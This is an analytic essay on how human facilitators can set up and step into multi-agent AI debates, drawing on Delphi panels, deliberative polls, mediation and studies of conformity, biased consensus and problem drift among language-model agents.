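# Where human facilitators should intervene in automated AI-to-AI deliberation

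## What AI-to-AI deliberation is and what facilitators do

AI-to-AI deliberation is an exchange in which several AI agents give reasons, respond to one another and may revise their answers before the system returns a joint result. Each agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, that has been given a role and instructions. Researchers mostly call this multi-agent debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of it, the earliest from 2023 and about half from 2025. In all of them, only AI agents took part in the debate.

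A facilitator is a person, a script or another AI model that guides such an exchange without being a party to it. An intervention is anything the facilitator does that changes the exchange, from sending a one-line message to stopping it entirely. "Moderation" is a narrower term. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) notes that computer scientists mostly use it for flagging or removing unwanted posts, while social scientists use "facilitation" to also cover active help with the discussion.

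### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a company asks three agents, A, B and C, whether a contract lets it cancel an order without penalty because the goods came late. A program sends each agent the question and the contract. Each agent writes an answer with reasons, without seeing the others' answers. A answers yes, and B and C answer no. The program then copies all three answers into each agent's next input and asks for a reply. A points out that the contract defines the delivery date as the day the goods reach the warehouse, not the day they leave the factory. C accepts this and switches to yes. B objects that the buyer never gave written notice. A round ends once every agent has had the chance to speak or revise its answer. After a second round, A and C still answer yes, and B still answers no.

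The answer the company gets now depends on the closing rule. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers the common ones. If each agent has one vote, yes wins by two to one. In a cumulative vote, each agent spreads up to 25 points over the possible answers, and the same three agents could return the opposite result. If A and C are lukewarm and each give 14 points to yes and 11 to no, while B gives all 25 to no, then no wins by 47 points to 28. Two agents out of three just satisfy a 66% consensus rule, but a unanimity rule sends all three into another round. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, asks for unanimity first and falls back on a supermajority when the turns run out. A judge can also decide, in which case a fresh agent reads everyone's final answer after three rounds and writes its own.

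Debates also differ in how the agents exchange answers. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the models answer either all at once or one after another, and stop at consensus or after four rounds. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses logic puzzles about the hidden roles of several players. The agents first state an answer and a confidence score for every player. They then debate one player at a time, reconsidering after each, and settle the result by majority vote, with a supervisor agent to break ties.

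Most published designs are simpler than that. Motger and colleagues counted 151 designs in the 141 studies they reviewed. In 72% of the designs, every agent reads every other agent's messages, and in 86%, agents receive messages word for word. A judge agent appears in 38%, but only 17% have an agent that manages the discussion by choosing speakers or steering the topic. So in most of these systems, only the program that passes the messages does any of a facilitator's job.

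### What people use it for

Scientific research is a well-documented use of AI-to-AI deliberation in 2026. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) presents a system of agents, built on Gemini, that proposes hypotheses, criticises them and ranks them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons and simulated debates. A supervisor agent plans the work, another agent writes the final research proposal, and a scientist reviews it. Organisations including the drug maker Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories have previewed a version for institutions. According to Nature Asia, the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, another multi-agent research system, both stress that a scientist would always be in the loop, but this leaves open at what stage. A scientist who reads only the final proposal may never see a good hypothesis that lost an early debate for a bad reason.

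Some commercial products resemble AI-to-AI deliberation but lack the back-and-forth between models. Microsoft's research assistant for office users, Researcher, has a "Model Council" feature that puts one question to GPT and Claude at the same time, keeps both reports and adds a summary. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* describes a companion feature, "Critique", in which Claude reviews GPT's answer before the user gets it. As described, neither feature is deliberation, because the models do not argue back. Motger and colleagues likewise do not count one-way feedback as debate.

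### Three human practices with a facilitator

People facilitated discussions long before language models existed, and some formats have explicit rules about what the facilitator may do.

A deliberative poll is meant to show what a population would think about an issue if it could discuss it under good conditions. The organisers draw a random sample, survey it, hand out briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal, and seat people in small moderated groups. The groups also put questions to balanced panels of experts. Then everyone answers the same survey again. A 2021 poll on climate and energy in the United States had 962 participants in 104 groups, plus 661 people who took both surveys without deliberating. The participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 propositions. The moderator in that poll was an automated platform from Stanford University. A moderator may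 bring in quiet members, stop abuse and move the group through its agenda, but may not argue for a side or supply facts, which should come from the briefing papers and the experts. The moderator also doesn't need to produce agreement, because the result is the set of individual answers in the second survey.

A Delphi panel collects judgements from experts who don't know who the other panellists are. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the method in the late 1940s and early 1950s, originally for forecasting. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) lists its four defining features as anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answer. In the classical version, the panellists first suggest issues, then rate them independently and explain their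 ratings. The conveners, who run the panel, send back an anonymous summary that shows each panellist the spread of ratings, the main reasons and the panellist's own earlier answers. Everyone may then revise their answers. Two or three rounds are usually enough. Consensus is a numerical threshold, such as 75% of ratings above 7 on a scale from 1 to 9.

Delphi conveners have a great deal of power before the process starts because they pick the experts, write the questions and define consensus. The RAND manual limits their discretion after that by advising them to decide in advance how many rounds to hold and whether to alter any questions along the way. Some panels add a live or online discussion with a moderator, who may ask neutral questions, draw out dissent and bring the conversation back to the topic, but should not press for agreement. Khodyakov and colleagues say one of the moderator's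 main tasks is to prevent "forced consensus", in which dissenters change their answers just to get the process over with.

Mediation is negotiation between parties in a dispute with the help of a neutral third party who has no power to decide the outcome. The mediator usually sets ground rules, hears each side, and then works through the issues in joint meetings or in a caucus, a private talk with one party. The mediator normally keeps what a party reveals in caucus confidential unless that party agrees to release it. A mediator may choose the order of topics, restate a position in milder words, carry offers back and forth, and ask a party what it expects to happen without a deal. Either side can usually walk out. Mediators disagree about whether to give opinions. "Evaluative" mediators will tell a party how a court would probably rule, which "facilitative" mediators will not do. The judge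 agent in many AI debates is closer to an arbitrator than a mediator, because it hears the arguments and then decides.

### What an intervention can contain, and where it can enter

Korre and colleagues found no agreed taxonomy of facilitators' interventions, but all three human practices distinguish process interventions from content interventions. A process intervention concerns how the group works, such as whose turn it is, what comes next on the agenda, or which evidence is still missing. A content intervention adds facts, options or opinions about the question itself. In the contract example, a facilitator who says "B has raised written notice and nobody has answered; please do so before voting" is intervening on process, while one who says "The buyer gave written notice on 3 March" is intervening on content.

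It is not always clear whether an intervention is only about process. "Has anyone read clause 12?" has the form of a process question, but a facilitator who asks it has probably read clause 12 and thinks it matters. Delphi feedback that only reports the spread of ratings adds no new facts about the question, but facilitators send it so that some participants will change their ratings. A process intervention can therefore shift the answer, so it is not necessarily neutral.

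Either kind can enter at five points:

- Before the start, when someone words the question and chooses the agents, the documents and the closing rule. The briefing papers of a deliberative poll are a content intervention made here, in the open and before the discussion begins, though after the first survey.
- Between rounds. Every agent has answered and none has begun the next reply, so the facilitator sees a complete set of positions. Delphi feedback belongs here.
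- During a round, which is easy only if the agents speak in turn. Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026), in *ARGSBASE*, describe a tool in which one person discusses a topic with several models; an AI moderator there can ask a speaker to clarify a vague term before the discussion moves on. When agents all answer at once, as in 47% of the designs that Motger and colleagues counted, a facilitator can only hold back or edit an answer before the others read it.
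- At the close, when the facilitator can delay the vote, ask for one more round, or record a disagreement instead of a winner.
- After the result. A person can accept it, reject it, send it back or take over the decision. Handing a decision from the automated system to a person is called escalation, and it can happen at the earlier points too.

### How agents differ from human groups

Advice from human facilitation rests on facts about people, and several of those facts do not hold for agents.

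The largest practical difference from human deliberation is that the operator can rewind an exchange between agents. A language model normally carries nothing over from one call to the next except what the program feeds back to it, and in 95% of the designs in Motger and colleagues' review, the agents' memory is limited to the current debate. If the operator deletes the last round from the transcript, the agents resume as if it had never happened, whereas a human moderator cannot take back a clumsy remark. The operator can also copy the exchange at round two and continue one copy with a message and the other without it, which is impossible with people. Facilitators therefore have less reason to be cautious about intervening than they would with people, at least where the agents only talk. Rewinding the transcript does not undo an email the agents have sent or a file they have changed. Comparing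 a single pair of copies also proves little, because a language model's output usually varies from run to run.

Private questioning is easier with AI agents than with people. When a human mediator meets one party alone in a caucus, the meeting takes time, and the other party may wonder what the mediator is hearing. With AI agents, the facilitator can copy the transcript, ask a copy of one agent what it would answer if the others had said nothing, and then delete the copy. The original agent has no trace of the question in its record. The copy's reply is still only model output, and facilitators would need to measure whether it predicts the agent's behaviour in the group better than the agent's public statements do.

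Agents do not get tired or take offence. Korre and colleagues describe human facilitators escalating informally from mild reminders to threats and finally sanctions. An agent will not leave because it is offended, so a facilitator could probably skip the milder steps. Delphi panels stop after two or three rounds partly because people drop out or give in. Agents' lack of fatigue removes one reason for that limit, but others remain. The transcript grows with every round, and some designs already summarise it to save money or to stay within the length of text a model can take in. Agents may also give way to a majority for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

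A human panel is useful because its members have different blind spots, whereas copies of one model largely share theirs. In Motger and colleagues' review, 81.5% of the designs include debates in which every agent runs on the same model. Designers often give the copies different characters to play, but one of the reviewed studies found that this alone may not make them reason differently. Different models can also share blind spots. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. Together, the eight reviews missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. In a separate test, nine AI adjudicators unanimously disagreed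 with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human reviews.

The standard in that study is human judgement, which is unreliable in peer review, so some of those unanimous verdicts may have been right. Still, a facilitator of people can treat agreement among independent experts as fairly good evidence, but a facilitator of agents has to allow for wrong consensus, where all the agents give the same incorrect answer.

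A facilitator's message can act as an instruction to an agent, and this may be the difference from human deliberation that matters most for how interventions are worded. Developers train language models to follow instructions in their input, which includes the facilitator's messages. A person who hears "has anyone considered the cost?" can ignore the question, but an agent may take it as an order to discuss cost or as a hint that its present answer is wrong. Turkstra and colleagues met a minor form of this problem when they had to remove the examples from their instructions to Llama 3.3 because the model tended to refer to them explicitly. A second model, Command R, did badly with the long instructions that suited Llama and needed a shorter, more directive set. A "neutral probing question" of the sort a Delphi moderator asks may therefore be neutral for one model but strongly influence another,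 and the only way to find out is to test it on the models in use.

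## Setting up the exchange before it starts

How often a facilitator has to step in depends partly on choices the operator makes before the exchange starts. The operator decides whether the agents first answer in private, what they see of one another, which models they run on, what their instructions imply about their relations, and what the agenda is. The Delphi panel is a good human model for this stage because its conveners act only between rounds, never while the experts are answering, so they have to design in any protection against a domineering expert or a hasty majority from the start.

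### One round of a Delphi panel

Suppose a buyer wants to know how likely a supplier is to miss a deadline, and asks five experts. Each gets the same briefing and privately returns a probability with a reason. The estimates are 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 80%. The convener calculates the median (30%) and the quartiles (25% and 35%), which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the classical procedure described in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001), the convener may then ask anyone outside the quartiles to explain why they differ from the majority. The expert at 20% cites the supplier's good record. The expert at 80% has heard that dockers at the supplier's port are about to strike. The convener sends everyone the median, the quartiles and the two explanations, all anonymous, and asks for a new estimate. The mean or median of the last round is the panel's answer.

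In Rowe and Wright's count of studies comparing accuracy, Delphi panels beat ordinary discussion groups in five, lost in one and tied in one. Against "statistical groups", whose members never interact and whose answers the researcher averages, they won twelve times, lost twice and tied twice. The second comparison matters more for agents, because averaging or voting on their separate answers takes less compute than a debate. But these counts don't show how large the gains were. Rowe and Wright call Delphi only "somewhat more accurate", and many of the experiments used students and simplified versions of the method.

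### Private first answers

Asking for the first estimate in private gives the convener a record of what each expert thought before hearing from the others. With agents this takes almost no extra work, and the record stays useful throughout the exchange. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran Delphi panels made up entirely of language models. They concluded that the spread of first-round answers was a better guide to the panel's uncertainty than the spread of final answers, which feedback had narrowed.

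Declaring a position to the group is different from answering in private, and an experiment in Geneva suggests that the declaration matters. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had 122 students discuss whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. The students talked in twelve groups of nine to eleven for about 75 minutes. In four groups, the moderator asked everyone to open by taking a position and justifying it. In another four, the moderator asked them only to introduce themselves, without taking a stance. The remaining four began by discussing the values, principles and facts that might bear on the decision, and took positions after about 40 minutes. Otherwise, the moderators only managed requests to speak.

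| | Position first | No position | Reflection first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of opinion change (0–10 scale) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Net shift in opinion | None detectable | 1.4 points less favourable | None detectable |
| Gain in factual knowledge | Yes | None detectable | Yes |
| Contributions with relevant facts | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Empty contributions | 7% | 16% | 15% |
| Pull of the group's prior opinion | 0.2 (not significant) | 1.1 | 0.5 (not significant) |

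The last row shows how many points a participant's shift in opinion rose for each extra point in the rest of the group's median prior opinion. The students who took no position changed their minds the most, but they learned nothing measurable and moved largely according to what their group already thought. A facilitator who judged these discussions by how many people changed their minds would probably have picked the worst format.

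There were only four groups per format, and the question had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show which format leads to the truth. It does separate private from public commitment, because all 122 students had filled in a private questionnaire beforehand. The questionnaire alone did not protect the no-position groups from conformity. This suggests that agents should share their private first answers and the reasons for them, rather than only record them. Many AI debates already do this, as in the contract example. The drawback among people was that opinions stopped changing, which Baccaro and colleagues attribute partly to a fear of losing face. An agent has no face to lose, but its earlier answer may still anchor it if that answer stays in the transcript.

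### Anonymity and what each agent sees

Khodyakov and colleagues give several reasons for anonymity in Delphi panels. It weakens the "halo effect", in which people judge a claim by their impression of the person making it. It also lets panellists voice unpopular opinions, and change their answers without embarrassment. Embarrassment is presumably irrelevant to agents, but a halo effect is plausible if a message is labelled "senior lawyer" or with the name of a well-known model, and such labels are easy to remove.

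Deleting authors' names may not stop agents from favoring their own model's answers. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had six identical agents compare pairs of answers, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. When the agents ran on GPT-3.5 and their output had little randomness, they settled on a strong preference for GPT-3.5's answers. If that preference comes from the style of the text, it will remain after the names are deleted.

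The next choice is what feedback to pass on to the participants. Rowe and Wright cite two early experiments in which panels that got feedback did no better, or did worse, than people who estimated again without any. They suspected that the feedback, mostly bare averages, contained too little information. Their own 1996 experiment compared three conditions for re-estimating: no feedback, means and medians, and the other panellists' reasons without averages. Accuracy improved most with reasons. People in that condition changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The larger changes in the other two conditions did not tend to improve accuracy. Rowe and Wright report the direction of these effects but not their size.

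The deadline example shows why this could happen. Showing only the median of 30% pushes the expert who knows about the strike towards the rest of the group, while sharing the expert's reason for estimating 80% moves the group towards the expert.

Best (1974), also cited by Rowe and Wright, found that reasons plus averages can beat averages alone. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) reports that in a later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl, either statistics or arguments improved accuracy over no feedback, so averages can sometimes help. Rowe and Wright recommend sending the mean or median together with reasons from all panellists, including those who agree, because people can reach the same estimate by different routes. I expect the advantage of reasons to be smaller among agents, since a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer.

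There is less evidence that panellists need to talk to one another directly. In the nominal group technique, people discuss the feedback aloud before making their final estimates in private. Rowe and Wright list six comparisons of this technique with Delphi, of which two favoured the nominal group technique, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. They suspect that discussion gives too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent panellists.

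A panel doesn't have to be large. Two experiments, one with panels of five to eleven and the other with three to eleven, found no clear effect of size on performance. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found that group size affected how likely people were to revise a forecast, but not how much their forecasts improved. Larger panels are still manageable. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that exchanging reasons among up to 19 people overloaded or demotivated them. For AI agents, the limits on panel size are more likely to be cost and transcript length.

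### Delphi panels made of language models

In Lorenz and Fritz's system, people only have to specify the problem, and a language model acts as both the convener and the experts. A typical panel has five agents with different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each agent privately gives an estimate, a plausible range and a rationale. A mediator model then writes a summary of the statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement, without identifying who held which view. The agents read the summary and revise their answers.

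To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz used published success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. For panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, estimates correlated with true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the remaining agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Each panel answered only once, so the mediator played no part. The results show that averaging five private estimates works well here, but not whether the feedback round adds anything.

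The tests that did include feedback compared AI panels with human ones on questions that have no known answer. In one test, about the chance that an attacker with AI help could develop malware, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. This is reassuring about the panel as a whole, but again it doesn't show how much the mediator contributed.

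Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, also automated the organiser. They wrote the opening questions themselves, then had a single model, GPT-4o mini, play both the organiser and the experts. The organiser turned the experts' open answers into questions with a five-point scale, and used the ratings to write new open questions. The process ran for five rounds whether or not the panel agreed, so that no person had to supervise it and decide when to stop.

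Two of Bertolotti and Mari's decisions look doubtful. Human conveners often pay special attention to the questions on which panellists disagree, but they built the next round from average answers alone, on the grounds that agents don't tire. An outlier may still know something the others don't, like the expert who knew about the strike. Bertolotti and Mari also consider the bandwagon effect negligible, arguing that agents don't differ in strength of personality, but the conformity experiments described below suggest that the effect matters.

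In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025), a human facilitator restricted Gemini 2.5 Pro to an approved set of public sources, gave it the questions, and analysed its answers alongside those of human experts. Gemini reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published expert statements on subjects such as insomnia and concussion. It also agreed in direction with a new panel of six clinicians on 95% of items. In two later studies, on endurance and strength training, panels of six senior experts reached some form of consensus on more than 90% of items.

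I would put limited weight on the 95% figure for the published statements. Even when a model's sources are restricted, it may have seen the statements, or later discussion of them, in training. This problem affects the figure for the new clinicians less. In both training studies, everyone answered only once, and the facilitator could reclassify a disagreement as "conditional consensus" if the experts' explanations showed that they had different circumstances in mind. This is a sensible use of the facilitator, but it gives that person considerable influence over the main result.

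### Which models to mix

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much variety different personas add to copies of one model. On questions about ransomware, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After mediation, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A facilitator who wants disagreement to last long enough to examine should therefore vary the models before varying the personas.

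Okawa offers a theory of what goes wrong when agents are too alike, borrowed from the physics of magnets. Suppose each agent chooses between two options, X and Y. Let *m* be the share choosing X minus the share choosing Y, so that it runs from −1 (all Y) to 1 (all X). Leaving out the random variation that comes with small groups, the balance in the next round is approximately:

*m*(next) = tanh[(*λzm* + *h* + *b*) / *T*]

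Here *λ* is how strongly each agent tends to conform, *z* is the number of other agents it sees, *h* is the pull of the correct answer, and *b* is the model's bias towards one option. *T* is noise, which operators can adjust through a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is. The S-shaped function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

The group amplifies small leanings when *λz*/*T*, the strength of conformity relative to noise, is above about 1. As a made-up example, let *λz* be 2, *h* be 0 because neither option is correct, and the individual bias *b* be 0.1. Starting from an even split with *T* at 1, about 55% of agents choose X after one update and 98% after six. With the same bias and starting split but *T* at 4, the group settles at about 52.5%. In groups of three to ten agents, the shift between these two behaviors is gradual.

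Okawa's experiments broadly fit this picture. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, asked to build share portfolios, settled on a preference for American companies within a round or two at low temperatures and earned lower returns. In simpler tests, the agents picked between two meaningless symbols, or assigned stereotyped jobs to "Jane" or "John". Mixing models helped somewhat. Three-agent groups built from one model ended with values of *m* between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on the model and the bias imposed, while mixed groups ended between −0.5 and 0.2. The most extreme values correspond to an 85–15 split for single-model groups and a 75–25 split for mixed groups. A mixed panel can therefore still reach a biased consensus, and its agreement is only somewhat better evidence than that of a single-model panel.

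The theory also suggests other remedies. Letting each agent see fewer of the others weakened the collective bias in the symbol test. Giving agents different temperatures reduced bias and improved performance in the more realistic tasks, but those temperatures ran from 1.3 to 1.7, well above the 0.7 that Bertolotti and Mari used. I would be wary of using such high temperatures for work that needs careful reasoning, because the extra randomness could introduce mistakes. In the simpler tests, agents saw only one another's choices, not their reasons. This is the AI equivalent of feeding back bare averages, so the results may overstate conformity in exchanges where agents have to argue.

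Research on human groups also favours mixed panels. Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when the group is diverse and minority opinions have some protection. Adding a different model achieves little if the summary leaves out its objection.

### What agents are told about one another

Instructions often describe how agents should regard each other, as in "You are collaborating with trusted colleagues." Even a job title such as "reviewer" implies a relation. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested such statements in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, leaving the rest of the debate unchanged. Three agents running on different models answered privately, then revised twice after seeing one another's responses. The instructions described a positive, negative or neutral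 relation between the agents, in terms of their attitude to one another, their mutual trust, or their openness to one another's influence.

The largest reported effect came from influence. On 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, a team of open-weight models (models anyone can download) reached consensus on 33.8% of initially disputed questions when all the relations were negative, and on 76.9% when all were positive. Correct consensus rose from about 23% to 45% of disputed questions, and wrong consensus rose from 11.2% to 32.0%. The friendlier instructions therefore made agreement much more common but somewhat less reliable.

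Those figures compare two extremes, and few operators would tell their agents to resist one another, so a comparison with saying nothing about relations is more practical. Across two datasets, two teams and three kinds of relation, fully positive instructions gave lower accuracy than no instructions in 10 of 12 cases. Telling agents that their relations were neutral lowered both accuracy and the rate of consensus in all 12. Positive relations were more useful in a simulation where agents had to share a fishery without exhausting it, although the gains over no instructions varied by model. For factual questions, Shen and colleagues recommend leaving relations out unless a test on the task shows a benefit, which seems right to me.

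### The agenda

A classical Delphi panel starts with an open round in which panellists suggest the issues. Rowe and Wright think this round is valuable because it keeps panellists from having to answer questions they consider unbalanced or incomplete, but they note that experiments always skip it. They also advise conveners to word questions in a balanced way, with short definitions and without emotive terms or irrelevant information.

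An ambiguous question can spoil an otherwise well-designed exchange. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware studies, the briefing gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount that payers hand over ($550,000). The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but four of the five agents in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000, the average over all victims. The feedback round in each panel didn't fix the problem. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity by reading the agents' reasoning. When they reworded the question and ran it again, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability they asked about.

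Panels on two different models misread the question in the same way, so changing the model would not have helped much. A person reading the rationales from a short trial run would probably have caught the misreading.

### A set-up for three agents

An exchange on the contract question from the previous section, whether a buyer may cancel a late order without penalty, could run as follows. As far as I know, no experiment has tested this exact combination of choices, and some of them are judgement calls.

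1. **Choose the models and documents.** The operator picks three models from different developers and gives each the full contract and the correspondence. The instructions contain no personas and say nothing about how the agents should regard one another.

2. **Draw up the agenda.** Each agent privately lists the issues on which the answer depends. A script merges the lists, and a person reads the result. It might contain three issues: which date counts as delivery, whether the goods missed it, and whether the buyer had to give written notice. If the notice letter is missing from the file, this is a cheap moment to find out.

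3. **Try out the wording.** One agent answers the question as a trial, and the person checks that it has understood "without penalty" as intended. The operator then discards the trial, so that it can't influence the real answers.

4. **Collect private first answers.** Each agent answers yes, no or "cannot tell", gives a probability, and writes a reason under each issue with the clause it relies on. The program saves all three replies unchanged.

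5. **Pass on the reasons.** A script removes the agents' names, shuffles the order and sorts the reasons by issue. It copies them word for word, which is practical with only three agents and avoids relying on a mediator model to decide what matters. B's point about written notice appears under its own heading even if nobody else raised it.

6. **Leave out the vote count.** Rowe and Wright would include a summary of the answers. I would omit it here because "two of three say no" tells an agent nothing about the contract and may add pressure to conform. The reasons will still reveal roughly who stands where, so this is a small protection.

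7. **Ask for a revision.** Each agent answers again in private and names the reason or clause that changed its answer, or the objection it still finds unconvincing. The program saves these replies beside the first ones and applies the closing rule that the operator chose at the start.

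## Recognising a discussion that has gone off course

Even after a careful set-up, a facilitator has to notice when an exchange derails, meaning that it leaves its task or gets worse at it. The contract question from the earlier sections could derail in at least four ways:

- The agents leave the task. The company asked whether it may cancel without penalty, and by round three they are discussing how to keep the supplier's goodwill.
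- They go in circles. B raises the missing written notice, A repeats its point about the delivery date, and the next round is much the same.
- They pile up small harmful edits. Each round, somebody tidies the draft answer. One edit drops the words "if the buyer gave notice", and nobody puts them back.
- They take up a bad practice from one another. A cites a clause without opening the contract, nobody objects, and soon all three are citing clauses from memory.

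A single alarm is unlikely to catch all of these problems. A discussion that goes in circles produces a long transcript and an unchanged answer, while a harmful edit may remove only a few words and leave the text polished.

### Problem drift

*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) measures "problem drift", in which a group's answers get worse as the agents diverge from the original task. In the main experiment, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B played experts whose personas the same model had written to suit the question. They talked for seven turns, and each agent sent one message per turn. An agent could accept the current answer or propose another, and a vote settled the answer for that turn. The agents saw only the previous turn and its winning answer.

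The agents talked for seven turns but reached a first agreement within two in 99% of cases, so the experiment is largely about what happens when agents keep talking after they have agreed.

The ten tasks comprised three writing tasks, three reasoning tasks, three tests of knowledge and one test of following precise instructions. After each turn, Becker and colleagues scored the group's answer from 0 to 1 against the correct answer or a reference text. Their measure, FOCUS, is the change in that score:

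FOCUS(this turn) = score(this turn) − score(previous turn)

Drift is the sum of these changes. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 after the first turn, then 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. FOCUS is −0.1, 0 and −0.2, and the total is −0.3. A negative total means the debate has drifted. If the total later returns to zero or above, the debate has recovered.

The intermediate scores cancel out in the sum, so the total is the last score minus the first (0.6 − 0.9). More importantly for a facilitator, calculating each score requires the correct answer, and anyone who already had it would not need the debate. FOCUS can therefore find drift afterwards in a test with known answers, but it cannot alert a facilitator during a live debate.

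| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered (share of drifting debates) | Ended worse than after turn one | Ended better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing | 88.6% | 19.8% | 69.5% | 26.5% |
| Translation | 76.3% | 8.5% | 69.9% | 13.2% |
| Summarising | 74.6% | 19.0% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Commonsense puzzles (WinoGrande) | 14.9% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 6.8% |
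| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 13.1% | 25.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Algebra word problems (AQUA-RAT) | 8.4% | 39.1% | 4.7% | 3.8% |
| Multi-step yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 6.6% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

The remaining two tasks were graduate-level science questions and ethical judgements. The ethics debates had the highest recovery rate, at 45.4%. In all ten tasks, debates got worse more often than they improved.

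The figures for the writing tasks probably overstate the harm, because the score measures similarity to a reference text and can fall when agents replace one good translation with another. Drift is much rarer on multiple-choice questions but more serious, because the group moves from a right answer to a wrong one.

### What goes wrong in drifting debates

Eight human experts assessed 170 excerpts from drifting debates, each covering the turn in which the score fell and the turn before. They marked every type of error they saw. The most common was a lack of progress, such as repetition or circular argument, in 60 excerpts (35%). Poor feedback, including excessive criticism and excessive agreement, appeared in 45 (26%), and a lack of clarity, such as overanalysis or insignificant changes, in 43 (25%). Agents strayed off topic or ignored the task's instructions in only 35 (21%). The experts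 found none of the listed errors in 29 excerpts.

Repetition alone can't lower a score, because the score falls only if the answer changes. Becker and colleagues found that repetition often came with other errors. They suggest, plausibly, that this happens because agents that have agreed and run out of things to say start proposing small changes to an answer that was already good. If so, a facilitator should be wary of a debate that continues after agreement without new evidence. However, the experts saw only debates that had drifted, so their counts don't show whether repetition is rarer in debates that go well.

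### An automated detector and two repairs

Becker and colleagues also built DRIFTJudge, a detector that doesn't need the correct answer. It is another copy of the agents' model, and it compares the answers from two consecutive turns to detect whether the debate has drifted. Its 91% accuracy on MMLU-Pro is misleading, because it caught 57% of the real cases and only 15% of its alarms were correct.

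These figures imply that about 24 in every 1,000 turns drifted. The judge would catch 14 of them and raise 78 false alarms, whereas a judge that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 98% of turns. How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens when an alarm is raised.

One of the two repairs undid the drifting turn and generated it again. The other added a fourth agent, DRIFTPolicy, which advised the group at the end of that turn and had the experts' list of error types in its instructions. To test the repairs separately from the weak detector, Becker and colleagues triggered them with FOCUS, so the decision to intervene relied on the correct answer. Of 373 debates on MMLU-Pro, an average of 49 drifted without any repair, compared with 39.7 with advice (19% fewer) and 35.7 with the regenerated turn (27% fewer). The study's headline figure, that advice mitigated 31% of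 cases, applies to a weaker model, Qwen2 7B.

A real facilitator would have to rely on something like DRIFTJudge. When the judge triggered the repairs, redoing turns reduced Llama's average loss of accuracy over the debate from 4.65 percentage points to 2.59, and advice reduced Qwen2's from 3.66 to 0.08. The judge and advice together added 8.5% to the computation. On these figures, though, neither repair made a long debate more accurate than a short one.

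### Whether newer models still drift

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 are both models from 2024. More recent experiments mostly use other measures, and their results are mixed.

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of a model answer MMLU-Pro questions separately and then debate for three rounds. They counted "collapses", in which a correct majority became a wrong one, and "corrections", the reverse. They found 253 collapses in 6,925 debates. Phi-4-mini, a small model, collapsed in 5.2% of its debates, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each collapsed in one of 200.

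The 6,525 debates between models that Li and colleagues ran locally produced 804 corrections and 251 collapses. Becker and colleagues found more collapses than corrections on the same set of questions, perhaps because Li's debates were shorter and used different models. Extra reasoning did not remove either effect. When gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, moved from low to medium reasoning effort, collapses fell from 43 to 33 on 2,000 questions, and corrections fell from 78 to 49.

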